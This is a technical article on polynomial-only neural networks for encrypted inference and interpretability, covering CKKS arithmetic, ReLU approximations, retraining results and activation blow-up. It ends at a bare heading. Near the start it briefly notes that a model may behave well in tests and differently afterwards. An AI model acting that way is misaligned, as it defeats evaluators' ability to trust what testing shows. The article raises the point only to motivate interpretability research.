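# What encrypted inference research reveals about the cost of polynomial-only networks

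## What encrypted inference requires of a neural network

A polynomial network is a neural network that computes its output using only addition and multiplication. Between their layers of weighted sums, standard networks also compare numbers, take exponentials and divide. Two research communities would like to remove these extra operations. Cryptographers want to run networks on encrypted data, and the encryption scheme that suits neural networks best offers little besides addition and multiplication. Some interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want networks simple enough to analyse directly from the weights, which is easier with low-degree polynomials. Both communities want to know whether a polynomial network can match a standard one. Cryptographers have worked on this question for a decade, so most of the measurements come from them.

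The question matters for AI safety because developers do not understand the systems they train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Behavioural tests are of limited use, since a model may behave well during the tests and differently afterwards.

Most interpretability research tries to explain a model after it has been trained. In interpretability by design, the developer first picks an architecture that people can analyse, then trains it. One candidate is the bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) analyses these layers using only linear algebra. Another advantage, according to *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), is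 that a stack of polynomials is still a polynomial. However, Pearce and colleagues note that earlier attempts at interpretability by design, which forced models to work with concepts that people had defined beforehand, usually lost some accuracy. If polynomial networks turn out much weaker than standard ones, few developers will build them, and their readability won't improve safety if nobody deploys them.

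### One encrypted query

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete HE system for Llama-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights.

Suppose a hospital wants such a model, running in somebody else's data centre, to process a patient's notes. The hospital's computer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up the list of numbers that stands for each token, and encrypts the numbers. It sends these ciphertexts to the server along with evaluation keys, which let the server multiply and rearrange ciphertexts but not decrypt them. The server keeps the model's weights unencrypted and runs the ciphertexts through all 32 layers. It never sees the notes or anything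 computed from them in readable form, though the length of the text is public. The server sends back an encrypted result, which the hospital decrypts with a secret key that only it holds. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn whatever it can.

This arrangement limits what the network can contain, because the server can combine numbers but cannot inspect them. ReLU, the most familiar activation function (the nonlinear step that follows a weighted sum), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An ordinary processor does this by checking each number's sign, which encryption must hide from the server.

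Some protocols avoid the problem by involving the client in the non-polynomial steps. One such method, garbled circuits, requires 17.5 kilobytes of storage and communication for each ReLU, according to *Sisyphus* (Garimella, Jha and Reagen, 2021), and a large image classifier needs millions of ReLUs per image. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) points out that letting the client compute these steps itself requires it to stay online and exposes intermediate values to it. Such hybrid protocols can keep the standard operations, so they reveal little about polynomial networks. The useful evidence comes from systems in which the server does all the computation.

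### How CKKS computes

Most recent systems of that kind use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real and complex numbers, named after the initials of its four inventors. Cheon, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*. A CKKS ciphertext holds a vector of numbers, one per slot. *Cachemir* (2026), another system for encrypted language models, packs 32,768 slots into each ciphertext. Additions and multiplications act slot by slot, and a rotation shifts numbers from one slot to another, so the server can add up the entries of a vector.

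The security of the scheme depends on noise, a small random error that encryption adds to every message. Cheon and colleagues put the noise in the last digits and treated it like rounding error. In a toy version with a scale factor of 1,000, the client stores 1.5 as 1,500, which noise turns into 1,501, and stores 2 as 2,000. Multiplying 1,501 by 2,000 gives 3,002,000, at a scale of 1,000,000. Rescaling divides by 1,000, which leaves 3,002 and returns the scale to 1,000. The client decodes the result as 3.002, slightly more than the exact answer of 3.

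The arithmetic takes place modulo a very large number, the product of many primes. Each rescaling removes at least one prime from that product and lowers the ciphertext by one level. When no levels remain, the server cannot multiply any further. Multiplying by an unencrypted weight also uses up a level, according to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026), so even the linear parts of a network reduce the number left. A designer can start with more levels, but the modulus then gets longer in proportion and every operation slows down.

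The other option is bootstrapping, which restores a ciphertext's levels without decrypting it. Bootstrapping is slow, adds some error, and itself requires many successive multiplications. *Cachemir*, for example, sets the maximum level at 13 and needs a bootstrapping circuit 15 multiplications deep.

### Why degree matters

The multiplicative depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of successive multiplications. This depth, rather than the total number of multiplications, determines how many levels the computation uses. A server could compute *x*⁸ by multiplying by *x* seven times in a row, for a depth of seven, or by squaring three times (*x*², *x*⁴, *x*⁸), for a depth of three. Three is the minimum because one multiplication can at most double the degree (the highest power in a polynomial). A polynomial of degree *d* therefore needs a depth of at least log₂ *d*, rounded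 up.

In a network, the degrees of successive layers multiply. Consider two layers with one neuron each and squaring as the activation:

*h* = (*x* + 1)²

*y* = (*h* − 2)² = *x*⁴ + 4*x*³ + 2*x*² − 4*x* + 1

Each layer has degree 2, but the whole network has degree 4 as a function of its input. In general, *L* layers of degree *d* give a network of degree *d*^*L*, so ten layers of degree 4 give a degree of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. Depth grows much more slowly because the depths of the layers add. Those ten layers need a depth of 20, plus whatever depth the weights use.

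In the same small network, the high total degree makes large inputs produce far larger outputs. An input of 1 gives *y* = 4, an input of 10 gives 14,161, and an input of 100 gives 104,019,601. For this reason, deep polynomial networks are prone to escaping activations, in which internal values leave the range the designer planned for and then grow from layer to layer.

A single high-degree operation can also use many levels. *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (Baruch, Drucker and colleagues, 2023) cites an approximation of ReLU that chains three polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29, giving a composite degree of 11,745. The three polynomials need depths of at least 4, 5 and 5, so one activation takes at least 14 levels, more than *Cachemir*'s maximum of 13. Low-degree activations use fewer levels each, but *HE-PIM* (2026), which tests encrypted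 computation on hardware that calculates inside memory, reports that they can still use up to 16 levels once a network composes several layers.

### The operations that need a substitute

Much of a standard network is already polynomial. *SoK*, a survey of deep learning under HE (Podschwadt, Takabi and Hu, 2021), explains that convolutions and fully connected layers consist of additions and multiplications. Average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values, is also polynomial, as is batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies by stored constants and adds others. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the architecture behind language models) combines information from different tokens, multiplies pairs of encrypted values, which CKKS can do. A few other operations cause the problems.

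| Operation | Where it occurs | What it computes | Why it is not a polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Many convolutional networks | *x* if *x* is positive, otherwise 0 | It is zero on half the number line, and a polynomial with that property is zero everywhere |
| GELU, SiLU | Newer convolutional networks, transformers | *x* times a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1 | It is smooth but flattens towards zero on the left, where a non-constant polynomial grows without limit |
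| Max-pooling | Convolutional networks | The largest of several neighbouring values | It requires comparisons: max(*a*, *b*) equals *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*) |
| Layer normalisation, RMSNorm | Transformers, some convolutional networks | A vector divided by a measure of its own spread or size | It needs an inverse square root of a quantity that changes with every input |
| Softmax | Attention | Exponentials of the scores, each divided by their sum | Its outputs always lie between 0 and 1, and a non-constant polynomial has no such bounds |

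Designers can sometimes replace an operation with a similar one that is easier to compute under encryption. In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Baruch and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average pooling and layer normalisation with batch normalisation before changing the activations. Activations and softmax have no exact polynomial replacement, so the designer has to approximate the function over some interval or train a network that does without it.

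### CryptoNets

This line of work starts with *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016), which ran a small convolutional network on encrypted images of handwritten digits from MNIST, an easy standard benchmark. CKKS did not exist yet, but the restriction to additions and multiplications was the same. CryptoNets replaces ReLU with squaring, which adds only one to the depth, and replaces max-pooling with a scaled form of average pooling. It reached 99% accuracy and made around 59,000 predictions per hour on a single PC. That throughput depends on filling the slots with many images at once, and Podschwadt and colleagues point out that systems of this type have a large overhead on small batches.

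Squaring is good enough for MNIST. Garimella and colleagues later trained a small convolutional network with squares to 99.45% accuracy, against 99.32% for the same network with ReLU. But MNIST is too easy to show much about harder tasks. Their table of earlier work lists seven systems that replaced every activation with a polynomial of degree 6 or less. Four had succeeded only on MNIST. The other three had also succeeded on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but none had succeeded on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

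### What encryption costs and what polynomials cost

A result about encrypted networks mixes two kinds of cost, and only one of them matters to somebody who wants a readable network and has no plan to encrypt it. Kern and colleagues write the output of an encrypted network as a sum:

*f*_CKKS(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *e*_π(*x*) + *e*_CKKS(*x*)

Here *f* is the original network, *e*_π is the error from replacing its activations with polynomials, and *e*_CKKS is the random error from encryption. Without encryption, *e*_CKKS is zero but *e*_π remains.

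Encryption accounts for almost all of the slowness. Fan and colleagues' system takes 366.4 seconds to process 128 tokens on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that needs well under a second for the same job without encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for Llama-3-8B with 128 encrypted tokens on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Little of the time goes into the polynomial substitutes. In an older design that Fan and colleagues adapted to Llama and profiled, one layer took 59.24 seconds, of which matrix multiplication took 44.80 seconds and normalisation, softmax and activation together took 5.32. *MOAI* (2026) reports a similar breakdown for the same model with a one-token input. Each layer spent 18.33 seconds on multiplication by weight matrices, 3.36 on bootstrapping and 0.82 on the activation. Most of the time therefore goes into operations that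 every network performs, which are slow here because they run under encryption. The limited numerical precision also comes from the encryption scheme.

Polynomials can themselves cause lost accuracy, unstable training and odd behaviour on unusual inputs, even without encryption. Baruch and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce published results for large image classifiers that used the 15-27-29 approximation of ReLU, even on unencrypted data with 96-bit floating-point numbers. Encryption noise and limited precision are therefore unlikely causes of that failure.

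The separation is imperfect because encryption also affects which networks researchers choose to build. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, require very little computation in ordinary networks. Under HE the two terms may be at different levels, and Baruch and colleagues removed or moved skip connections to save time. Without encryption, a designer could leave them in place. Some of the accuracy loss that HE researchers report may therefore come from changes made to reduce latency, and the gap they measure could overstate the loss caused by polynomials alone.

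### High-degree copies and low-degree networks

Researchers have built polynomial networks in two ways. A high-degree copy, such as Fan and colleagues' Llama, is a trained standard network in which close polynomial approximations replace the non-polynomial operations. Its SiLU approximations needed an average degree of 64 at the strictest error limit and about 31 at a looser one. A low-degree network, such as CryptoNets, uses polynomials of about degree 2 to 4 in each operation and must be trained with them, either from scratch or through retraining.

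For cryptographers the choice is mainly practical, because copies keep the accuracy of the original but use many levels, while low-degree networks run faster but are harder to train. Copying does not help interpretability, because a copy has the same learned structure as the opaque network it came from, and an activation of degree 11,745 is no easier to analyse than the ReLU it imitates. Pearce and colleagues' methods rely on layers of degree 2. A copy that matches its original therefore helps private inference, but the case for readable networks depends on low-degree networks that perform well on hard tasks. Garimella and colleagues regarded low-degree replacement on large datasets and models as the ideal solution, but in 2021 they could find nobody who had achieved it.

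## Copying standard activations with high-degree polynomials

In a high-degree copy, each polynomial has to stay close to the activation it replaces for every input that activation will receive. The usual measure of closeness is the largest error anywhere on an interval. For a function *f*, an interval *I* and a maximum degree *d*, Fan and colleagues write the smallest achievable value of that error as

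*E*_d(*f*; *I*) = min over polynomials *p* of degree at most *d* of ( max over *x* in *I* of |*f*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)| )

The polynomial that reaches this minimum is called the best uniform approximation, or minimax polynomial. By a theorem of Chebyshev's, a polynomial is minimax exactly when its error reaches its maximum size at *d* + 2 or more points, with the sign alternating from one point to the next. With fewer such points, a small change to the coefficients would reduce the maximum error.

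The Remez algorithm searches for a polynomial with this property:

1. Pick *d* + 2 points in the interval.
2. Find the polynomial whose errors at those points have equal size and alternating sign. This takes one system of linear equations.
3. Locate the places where that polynomial's error really peaks, and use them as the new points.
4. Repeat until the peaks are almost equal.

The Remez algorithm requires a degree chosen in advance, so Fan and colleagues run it with increasing degrees until the error drops below their limit. According to Kern and colleagues, Remez polynomials are only about twice as precise as those from Chebyshev interpolation, a simpler method.

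### One ReLU, worked through

ReLU equals (*x* + |*x*|)/2, so the only difficult part is |*x*|. On [−1, 1] the best quadratic is

*p*(*x*) = *x*/2 + *x*²/2 + 1/16

This quadratic is 1/16 too high at −1, 0 and 1, and 1/16 too low at −½ and ½. A quadratic is optimal if its error reaches its maximum size at four points, alternating in sign. This one does so at five, which is enough for a cubic, so adding an *x*³ term would not reduce the maximum error.

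The approximation is very inaccurate outside the interval. At *x* = 10 it gives about 55 instead of 10, and at *x* = −10 it gives about 45 instead of 0.

Raising the degree reduces the error slowly. Bernstein showed early in the twentieth century that the smallest possible error for |*x*| on [−1, 1] approaches 0.28/*n* as the degree *n* grows, so the error for ReLU is about 0.14/*n*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, ran the Remez algorithm up to degree 200, and a line fitted to their results gives almost the same constant. An error of 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, therefore requires a degree near 570.

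That is for inputs between −1 and 1. A polynomial *r* fitted on this interval can be stretched to [−*B*, *B*] by computing *B*·*r*(*x*/*B*), but this also multiplies the error by *B*. On [−10, 10], the error is about 1.4/*n*, so the same precision requires a degree of about 5,700.

### Smooth activations

ReLU needs high-degree polynomials because of its corner at zero. Doubling the degree only halves the error. GELU and SiLU have no corner and are analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes them exactly around every point. Kern and colleagues explain that the error for such functions eventually shrinks like ρ⁻ⁿ, where n is the degree and ρ is some number greater than 1, so adding a fixed number to the degree halves the error. The SiLU polynomials in Fan and colleagues' Llama had an average degree of 64 and reached an error of 2⁻¹² over intervals fitted to each layer. ReLU would need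 nine times that degree to reach the same error, even on [−1, 1].

GELU's advantage over ReLU shrinks as the interval widens. Over [−100, 100], GELU's rounded bend is so narrow that it looks much like ReLU's corner. Kern and colleagues copied small networks, replacing the activations with degree-119 polynomials, and computed a guaranteed limit on how far any output could move. For a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the limit was 2.93 with ReLU and 0.0003 with GELU. For a network that predicts the remaining useful life of equipment, it was 40.43 with ReLU and 3.87 with GELU. They attribute the smaller improvement to the second network's wider activation ranges.

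However, a tighter limit did not always mean a more accurate copy. In the larger CIFAR-10 network, copying at degree 119 cut accuracy from 77.28% to 65.20% with GELU, but only from 76.30% to 72.35% with ReLU. The guaranteed limits in that case (86 for GELU, 232 for ReLU) were several times larger than the network's outputs, so they were little use for predicting accuracy. At degree 247, the GELU copy recovered to 75.13% and the ReLU copy matched its original.

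### Composing polynomials to imitate the sign function

Lee and colleagues avoided fitting one enormous polynomial. They used the identity

ReLU(*x*) = (*x* + *x*·sgn(*x*))/2

where sgn(*x*) is 1 for positive *x* and −1 for negative *x*. The task is then to push every positive number towards 1 and every negative number towards −1, and several small polynomials can do this in succession.

The cubic (3*x* − *x*³)/2 moves any number between 0 and 1 closer to 1. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0.1, gives 0.150, 0.223, 0.328, 0.475, 0.659, 0.845, 0.966 and 0.998. Each round takes two multiplications of variable quantities, so these eight rounds take 16 and evaluate a polynomial of degree 3⁸, or 6,561. Inputs very close to zero don't get near 1 in eight rounds, but this does little harm because the formula for ReLU multiplies the sign by *x*, which keeps the error small when *x* is tiny.

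Lee and colleagues fit each polynomial to the range of values that the previous one produces, instead of repeating one cubic. For an error of 2⁻¹⁴ on [−1, 1], they compose polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29, which takes 28 multiplications between encrypted values. By their estimate, a single polynomial with the same error would have degree 2,304 and take 98 multiplications. The composition needs more depth, however, with 15 levels, while a polynomial of degree 2,304 could be evaluated in 12. Its effective degree (the product of the component degrees) is the 11,745 mentioned earlier, about five times what the accuracy requires.

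The same approximation also works for max-pooling, since the larger of two numbers can be computed using ReLU. Finding the largest of nine values takes four rounds of comparisons, and errors build up with each round.

Compositions produce even larger errors than the quadratic when an input falls outside the interval. Lee and colleagues publish coefficients for a coarser version made of two degree-7 polynomials. It gives 0.993 at *x* = 1, where the correct value is 1, but about 1,607 at *x* = 1.1.

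### Copying whole image classifiers

Lee and colleagues proved that the copied network's final outputs differ from the original's by at most *C*·2^−α, where 2^−α is the error of the ReLU approximation on [−1, 1] and *C* does not depend on α. A precise enough approximation therefore brings the copy's outputs as close to the original's as desired, provided that every internal value stays within [−*B*, *B*].

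The constant can be huge because each ReLU adds an error of up to *B*·2^−α, and each linear layer can magnify the errors that reach it. If every layer can double those errors, the total after ten layers can reach 1,023 times the maximum error of one activation.

Trained networks were far less sensitive than this worst case. Lee and colleagues copied ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier with 88.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, without retraining and with *B* = 50. At α = 9, where each ReLU can be wrong by about 0.1, the copy did no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 20% at α = 10, 81% at α = 11 and 88.41% at α = 14. Greater depth did not reduce accuracy at α = 10, where a copy of the 110-layer ResNet reached 67%.

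In the same test, Lee and colleagues put low-degree polynomials, either *x*² or a quadratic with smaller coefficients, into their trained networks, and accuracy fell to around 10%, the level of guessing. Ten epochs of retraining did restore much of the accuracy for some coarse compositions. At α = 7, ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 10% to 80%.

They then tested the method on ImageNet, a benchmark of large photographs in a thousand classes. With the 15-27-29 composition, *B* = 400 for ReLU and no retraining, a copy of ResNet-152 scored 77.52% on unencrypted images, against 78.31% for the original. VGG-19 lost 0.76 percentage points and Inception-v3 lost 0.31. GoogLeNet gained 1.63, which is odd, because a close copy should give nearly the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones.

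The ResNet-152 result is in doubt because Baruch and colleagues could not reproduce it. They tried ResNet-50 and a network they call ResNet-150. Rounding is an unlikely cause; more plausibly, some values left the approximation range. Lee and colleagues set *B* by adding a margin to the largest input they observed, and the jump from 0.993 to 1,607 shows how little it takes to exceed such a margin. One failed replication doesn't refute the result, and it doesn't affect the theorem or the CIFAR-10 experiments. But the 2021 results aren't enough to show that copying very deep ImageNet networks is routine.

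### Lower degrees through retraining

Tong, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Low-Degree Polynomial Approximation of Non-polynomial Operators for Fast Private Inference*, asked how far the degree could fall if the network was allowed to adapt. Their method, SMART-PAF, still starts from a trained network and a composition that imitates the sign function. It then does four things:

- It adjusts each polynomial's coefficients to the inputs that its own layer usually receives, so that the fit is best where most of the data lie.
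- It replaces one operation at a time and fine-tunes after each replacement, which keeps errors from piling up all at once.
- It alternates between training the polynomial coefficients and training the other weights, because a small change in a coefficient affects every value that passes through the layer.
- During training it divides the inputs of each polynomial by the largest value in the current batch, so that they always lie in [−1, 1].

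That last step requires finding a maximum, which a polynomial network cannot do, so Tong and colleagues fix each scale in the finished network at the largest value seen in training. Their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with both ReLU and max-pooling replaced, show how much this change affects accuracy. They report 69.3% accuracy for the original network.

| Component degrees | Effective degree | Replaced, no fine-tuning | Full method, scale set per batch | Full method, fixed scale |
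|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 15 | 7.8% | 57.8% | 6.5% |
| 5, 5 | 25 | 14.1% | 64.1% | 57.3% |
| 5, 7 | 35 | 28.0% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| 7, 7 | 49 | 51.2% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 81 | 30.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |

Only the last column describes a true polynomial network. At degree 15, the network reaches 57.8% when its inputs are certain to stay in range and 6.5% when they are not. It therefore loses about 11 points because of the polynomial's coarse shape and another 51 because its inputs can leave the range.

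ResNet-18 has only one max-pooling layer, but replacing it lowers accuracy a surprising amount. With the four cubics and no fine-tuning or coefficient adjustment, accuracy was 51.3% when only the ReLUs were replaced and 30.3% when the max-pooling layer was replaced too.

*ULD-Net* (Xie, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using ResNet-18 on ImageNet, as a baseline for its own degree-2 network. It reports accuracies of 69.35% for Lee and colleagues' approach with degree 6,075, 69.40% for SMART-PAF with degree 81, and 69.76% for the original network. The 69.35% figure calls for some caution because Lee and colleagues' own ImageNet experiments do not include ResNet-18.

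Papers label the degrees of these polynomials inconsistently. Lee and colleagues define a separate composition for each level of precision α, and their ImageNet results all use the one for α = 14, with component degrees 15, 27 and 29. The 6,075 in Xie and colleagues' table is the product of the component degrees for α = 13, which are 15, 15 and 27. Tong and colleagues compare their method with a "27-degree" polynomial, where 27 is the sum of the component degrees for α = 10, which are 7, 7 and 13. They also call their own composition of four cubics "14-degree", although its effective degree is 3⁴, or 81.

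The main finding is still that both methods come within half a point of the original. The 0.05-point gap between them is too small to rank them, since it amounts to 25 of the 50,000 validation images. There is also no good evidence that SMART-PAF improves on the original, as it scores 0.1 points above the baseline that Tong and colleagues use but 0.36 below the one that Xie and colleagues use. SMART-PAF also keeps whichever version scores best on validation data at each stage, which may slightly inflate its final validation score.

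The fall in degree from 6,075 to 81 suggests that a faithful copy uses most of its degree to imitate ReLU's corner, which the task doesn't require. Once the weights can adapt, a much rougher activation works equally well. In Xie and colleagues' measurements, the lower degree halved the time for each encrypted activation and cut the time for the whole network by about a fifth. The gain for interpretability is smaller, because degree 81 is still far above degree 2.

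### What polynomial networks can represent

If low-degree networks could not represent the functions that standard networks learn, no training method could close the accuracy gap. Two theorems are relevant to whether they can, and at first they seem to contradict each other.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. They proved that, under mild continuity conditions on the activation, these networks can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired if and only if the activation is not a polynomial.

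Polynomials fail because adding up any number of polynomials of degree *d* gives another polynomial of degree at most *d*, so extra neurons cannot raise the degree. With one input and squaring as the activation, the output is always a quadratic. Such a network cannot approximate ReLU on [−1, 1] with a maximum error below 1/16, however many neurons it has.

In *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, Kidger and Lyons (2020) proved that networks with *n* inputs, *m* outputs and *n* + *m* + 2 neurons in each hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region, given enough layers. The activation must be continuous, not a straight line, and have a continuous, non-zero derivative at one or more points, and every polynomial of degree 2 or higher meets these conditions.

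Depth matters because degrees multiply from layer to layer. Squaring also lets a network multiply two values, since *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²)/2. Repeated multiplication gives every power of the inputs, and weighted sums of powers give every polynomial. Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval.

So the 1993 theorem is no reason to expect deep polynomial networks to perform poorly. It doesn't rule out shallow ones for a particular task either, because a classifier only has to separate its classes, not approximate every continuous function. CryptoNets, for example, classified handwritten digits well with squaring as its only activation function.

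The 2020 theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist at some depth, but not that the depth is practical. Bernstein's result implies that matching a single ReLU on [−1, 1] to within 2⁻¹² takes a total degree near 570, and therefore at least ten successive layers of squaring. This is not an estimate of the depth needed by a network trained with squares from the start, because such a network doesn't have to imitate ReLU. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen region, where a polynomial network can produce enormous values.

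Most importantly, neither theorem shows that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, will find suitable weights, even if they exist. Lee and colleagues could not train their ResNet and VGG models with quadratic activations, and report that the gradients exploded more severely as the networks got deeper.

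## Why deep low-degree networks become unstable

Exploding gradients stopped Lee and colleagues from training deep quadratic networks. Such networks can also fail in the forward pass, which turns an input into an output and involves no training. Garimella and colleagues named this second problem "escaping activations". A network whose activations escape either overflows, because a number has become too large for the computer to store, or produces a finite but useless output.

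### The forward pass

Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, replaced ReLU with a polynomial of degree 4, which they fitted on [−5, 5]. With rounded coefficients it is

*p*(*x*) = 0.314 + 0.5*x* + 0.156*x*² − 0.00293*x*⁴

At *x* = 5 the polynomial gives 4.9, and at *x* = 6 it gives 5.1, which is still tolerable. Further out, the *x*⁴ term dominates. If several of these activations are applied in a row with nothing in between, an input of 12 becomes −32, then about −2,900, then about −2 × 10¹¹. The fourth result exceeds in magnitude 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number that ordinary single-precision arithmetic can hold. An input of 10 doesn't overflow, so there is no sign of an error, but it becomes −8.4, then −7.2, then −3.2, where ReLU would have returned 10 every time.

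In a real network, the weighted sums between activations can shrink a large value, but they also pass it to many neurons in the next layer, so one large value can soon produce a whole layer of them.

### How fast a small excess grows

An input of 12 is far outside the range. To see what happens to inputs that are only slightly unusual, Xie and colleagues analysed a simplified network that alternates normalisation layers with polynomials. Each normalisation layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation.

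Suppose that these constants suit a typical input exactly, so that its values have variance 1 whenever they reach a polynomial. A second, unusual input passes through the same layers with the same constants, and its values have variance *v*. Treat them as normally distributed, so that each equals √*v*·*Z*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable. If the polynomial's highest term is *a*·*x*^*d*, that term dominates for large values:

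*p*(√*v*·*Z*) ≈ *a*·*v*^(*d*/2)·*Z*^*d*

The variance of this is *a*²·*v*^*d*·Var[*Z*^*d*]. The next normalisation layer divides by the variance that a typical input has at that point, Var[*p*(*Z*)]. From one layer to the next, therefore,

*v*(*i*+1) ≈ *c*·*v*(*i*)^*d*, where *c* = *a*²·Var[*Z*^*d*] / Var[*p*(*Z*)]

If the variance starts above *c*^(−1/(*d*−1)), it grows faster than exponentially with depth, because each layer raises the previous variance to a power instead of multiplying it by a constant.

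For *p*(*x*) = *x*², the two variances in the formula for *c* are equal, so *c* = 1 and each layer squares *v*. An input with 10% too much variance starts at *v* = 1.1.

| Squarings | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 446 | 21 |
| 8 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁴² | 2 × 10²¹ |
| 11 | 6 × 10⁸⁴ | 2 × 10⁴² |

For the first four layers the input would look unremarkable. After eleven, its standard deviation is about 10⁴², well beyond single precision.

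The model is crude because it leaves out the weighted sums and ignores the shift in the average from squaring, which would make the growth faster. Pure squaring is also close to the worst choice of quadratic. For example, *p*(*x*) = 0.5 + *x* + 0.1*x*² uses the scaling factors from Xie and colleagues' trainable quadratic as its coefficients. Its *c* is about 0.02, so the formula predicts an explosion only for inputs with more than about 51 times the typical variance. With the linear term included in the calculation, an excess of 10% grows to only 13% after eleven layers. A low-degree network can therefore be fairly tolerant of such excesses if its polynomials are nearly linear over their usual inputs, although each layer then adds less nonlinearity.

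### Why batch statistics do not protect an unusual input

Batch normalisation, the usual way to control the size of activations in image classifiers, computes one mean and one variance from a whole batch of training images, so a single unusual image has little influence on them. If 99 images have variance 1 and one has variance 4, the average variance is 1.03, and normalisation leaves that one image with a variance of about 3.9. By the recursion for squaring, its standard deviation passes 10¹⁸ after six layers.

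During training, batch normalisation still gives some protection. It makes the variance average 1 across the batch, so in a batch of 100 images no single image can have a variance above 100. If one image's values start to explode, they increase the batch variance, and dividing by it shrinks them along with everything else in the batch. At inference this feedback is gone, because the network normalises with constants stored during training, and a new image doesn't change them however extreme it is.

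Excesses of 10% are also common. Xie and colleagues measured the variance of individual samples, relative to the running average, in the normalisation layers of a ResNet-18 during training on ImageNet. The ratios followed a lognormal distribution with a spread parameter of 0.37, which implies that roughly three in ten were above 1.1. About 3 in 10,000 exceeded 3, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 exceeded 5. Even these rare cases matter because ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, and each image passes through many layers. A larger dataset or a deeper network gives more chances for an explosion, which helps explain why methods that worked on MNIST failed later. Xie and colleagues conclude that each sample needs its own normalisation. An attacker can also search for an input that causes an overflow, and Kern and colleagues found that networks built from sampled ranges are vulnerable to this.

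Batch normalisation is still useful. In a small CIFAR-10 network that Diaa and colleagues trained with their own method, it raised accuracy from 82.99% to 87.37% with polynomial activations and from 88.77% to 90.05% with ReLU. It does most of what is needed by keeping typical values in range, but it doesn't guarantee that the values for a particular image will stay there.

### The gradients

Polynomial activations can also make gradients too large during training. Backpropagation computes how a weight in an early layer affects the error by multiplying the slopes of all the activations after it. ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so the activations themselves never enlarge a gradient. A polynomial's slope has no such limit. In the earlier example, the slopes at 12, −32 and −2,900 are about −16, 370 and 290 million, and their product is around −1.7 × 10¹². At a normal learning rate, a training step using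 a gradient multiplied by that much would ruin the weights.

Gradients can also vanish. Squaring 0.9 ten times in a row gives about 10⁻⁴⁷, with a slope of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the early layers would learn almost nothing. Squaring 1.1 ten times instead gives a slope of about 10⁴⁵. *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim, 2025) describes vanishing and exploding gradients as particularly common with polynomials, and addresses them by choosing initial weights that preserve variance from layer to layer.

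Bilinear layers can have the same problem, although they contain no activation function. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026) point out in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* that when a layer multiplies the outputs of two linear maps, the gradient reaching one map is scaled by the output of the other. Large values therefore produce large gradients as well as large products.

Diaa and colleagues recorded how the two failures combine. They trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a degree-4 polynomial fitted on [−5, 5], changing nothing else about the training, and the weights became undefined within about three epochs. They then went back over the final steps and looked at the largest value entering and leaving each activation:

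- Three steps before the end, inputs were already out of range, but the outputs still resembled ReLU's.
- One step later, a single value in the first layer went too far. The next two layers magnified it, and the last activation produced about −2,000.
- That output created a very large gradient. After one more update, the values were so large that gradients and weights became undefined.

The forward pass failed first here, and the gradient then made the damage permanent. Ordinary training does not reliably correct this. The classification error penalises extreme outputs, but Diaa and colleagues observe that the gradients explode before the error has time to fall.

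A wider approximation range delays the failure. In *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Al Hossain and Rahman (2025) varied the range [−*B*, *B*] on which they fitted their polynomials. Small values of *B* made training unstable because inputs often fell outside the range. Very large values kept training stable but could sharply reduce accuracy, probably because the polynomial then fits ReLU badly where most inputs lie. Higher degrees needed a larger *B*. On CIFAR-10, Al Hossain and Rahman used *B* = 13 for degree 2, 20 for degree 4 and 35 for degree 8.

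### PolyKervNets

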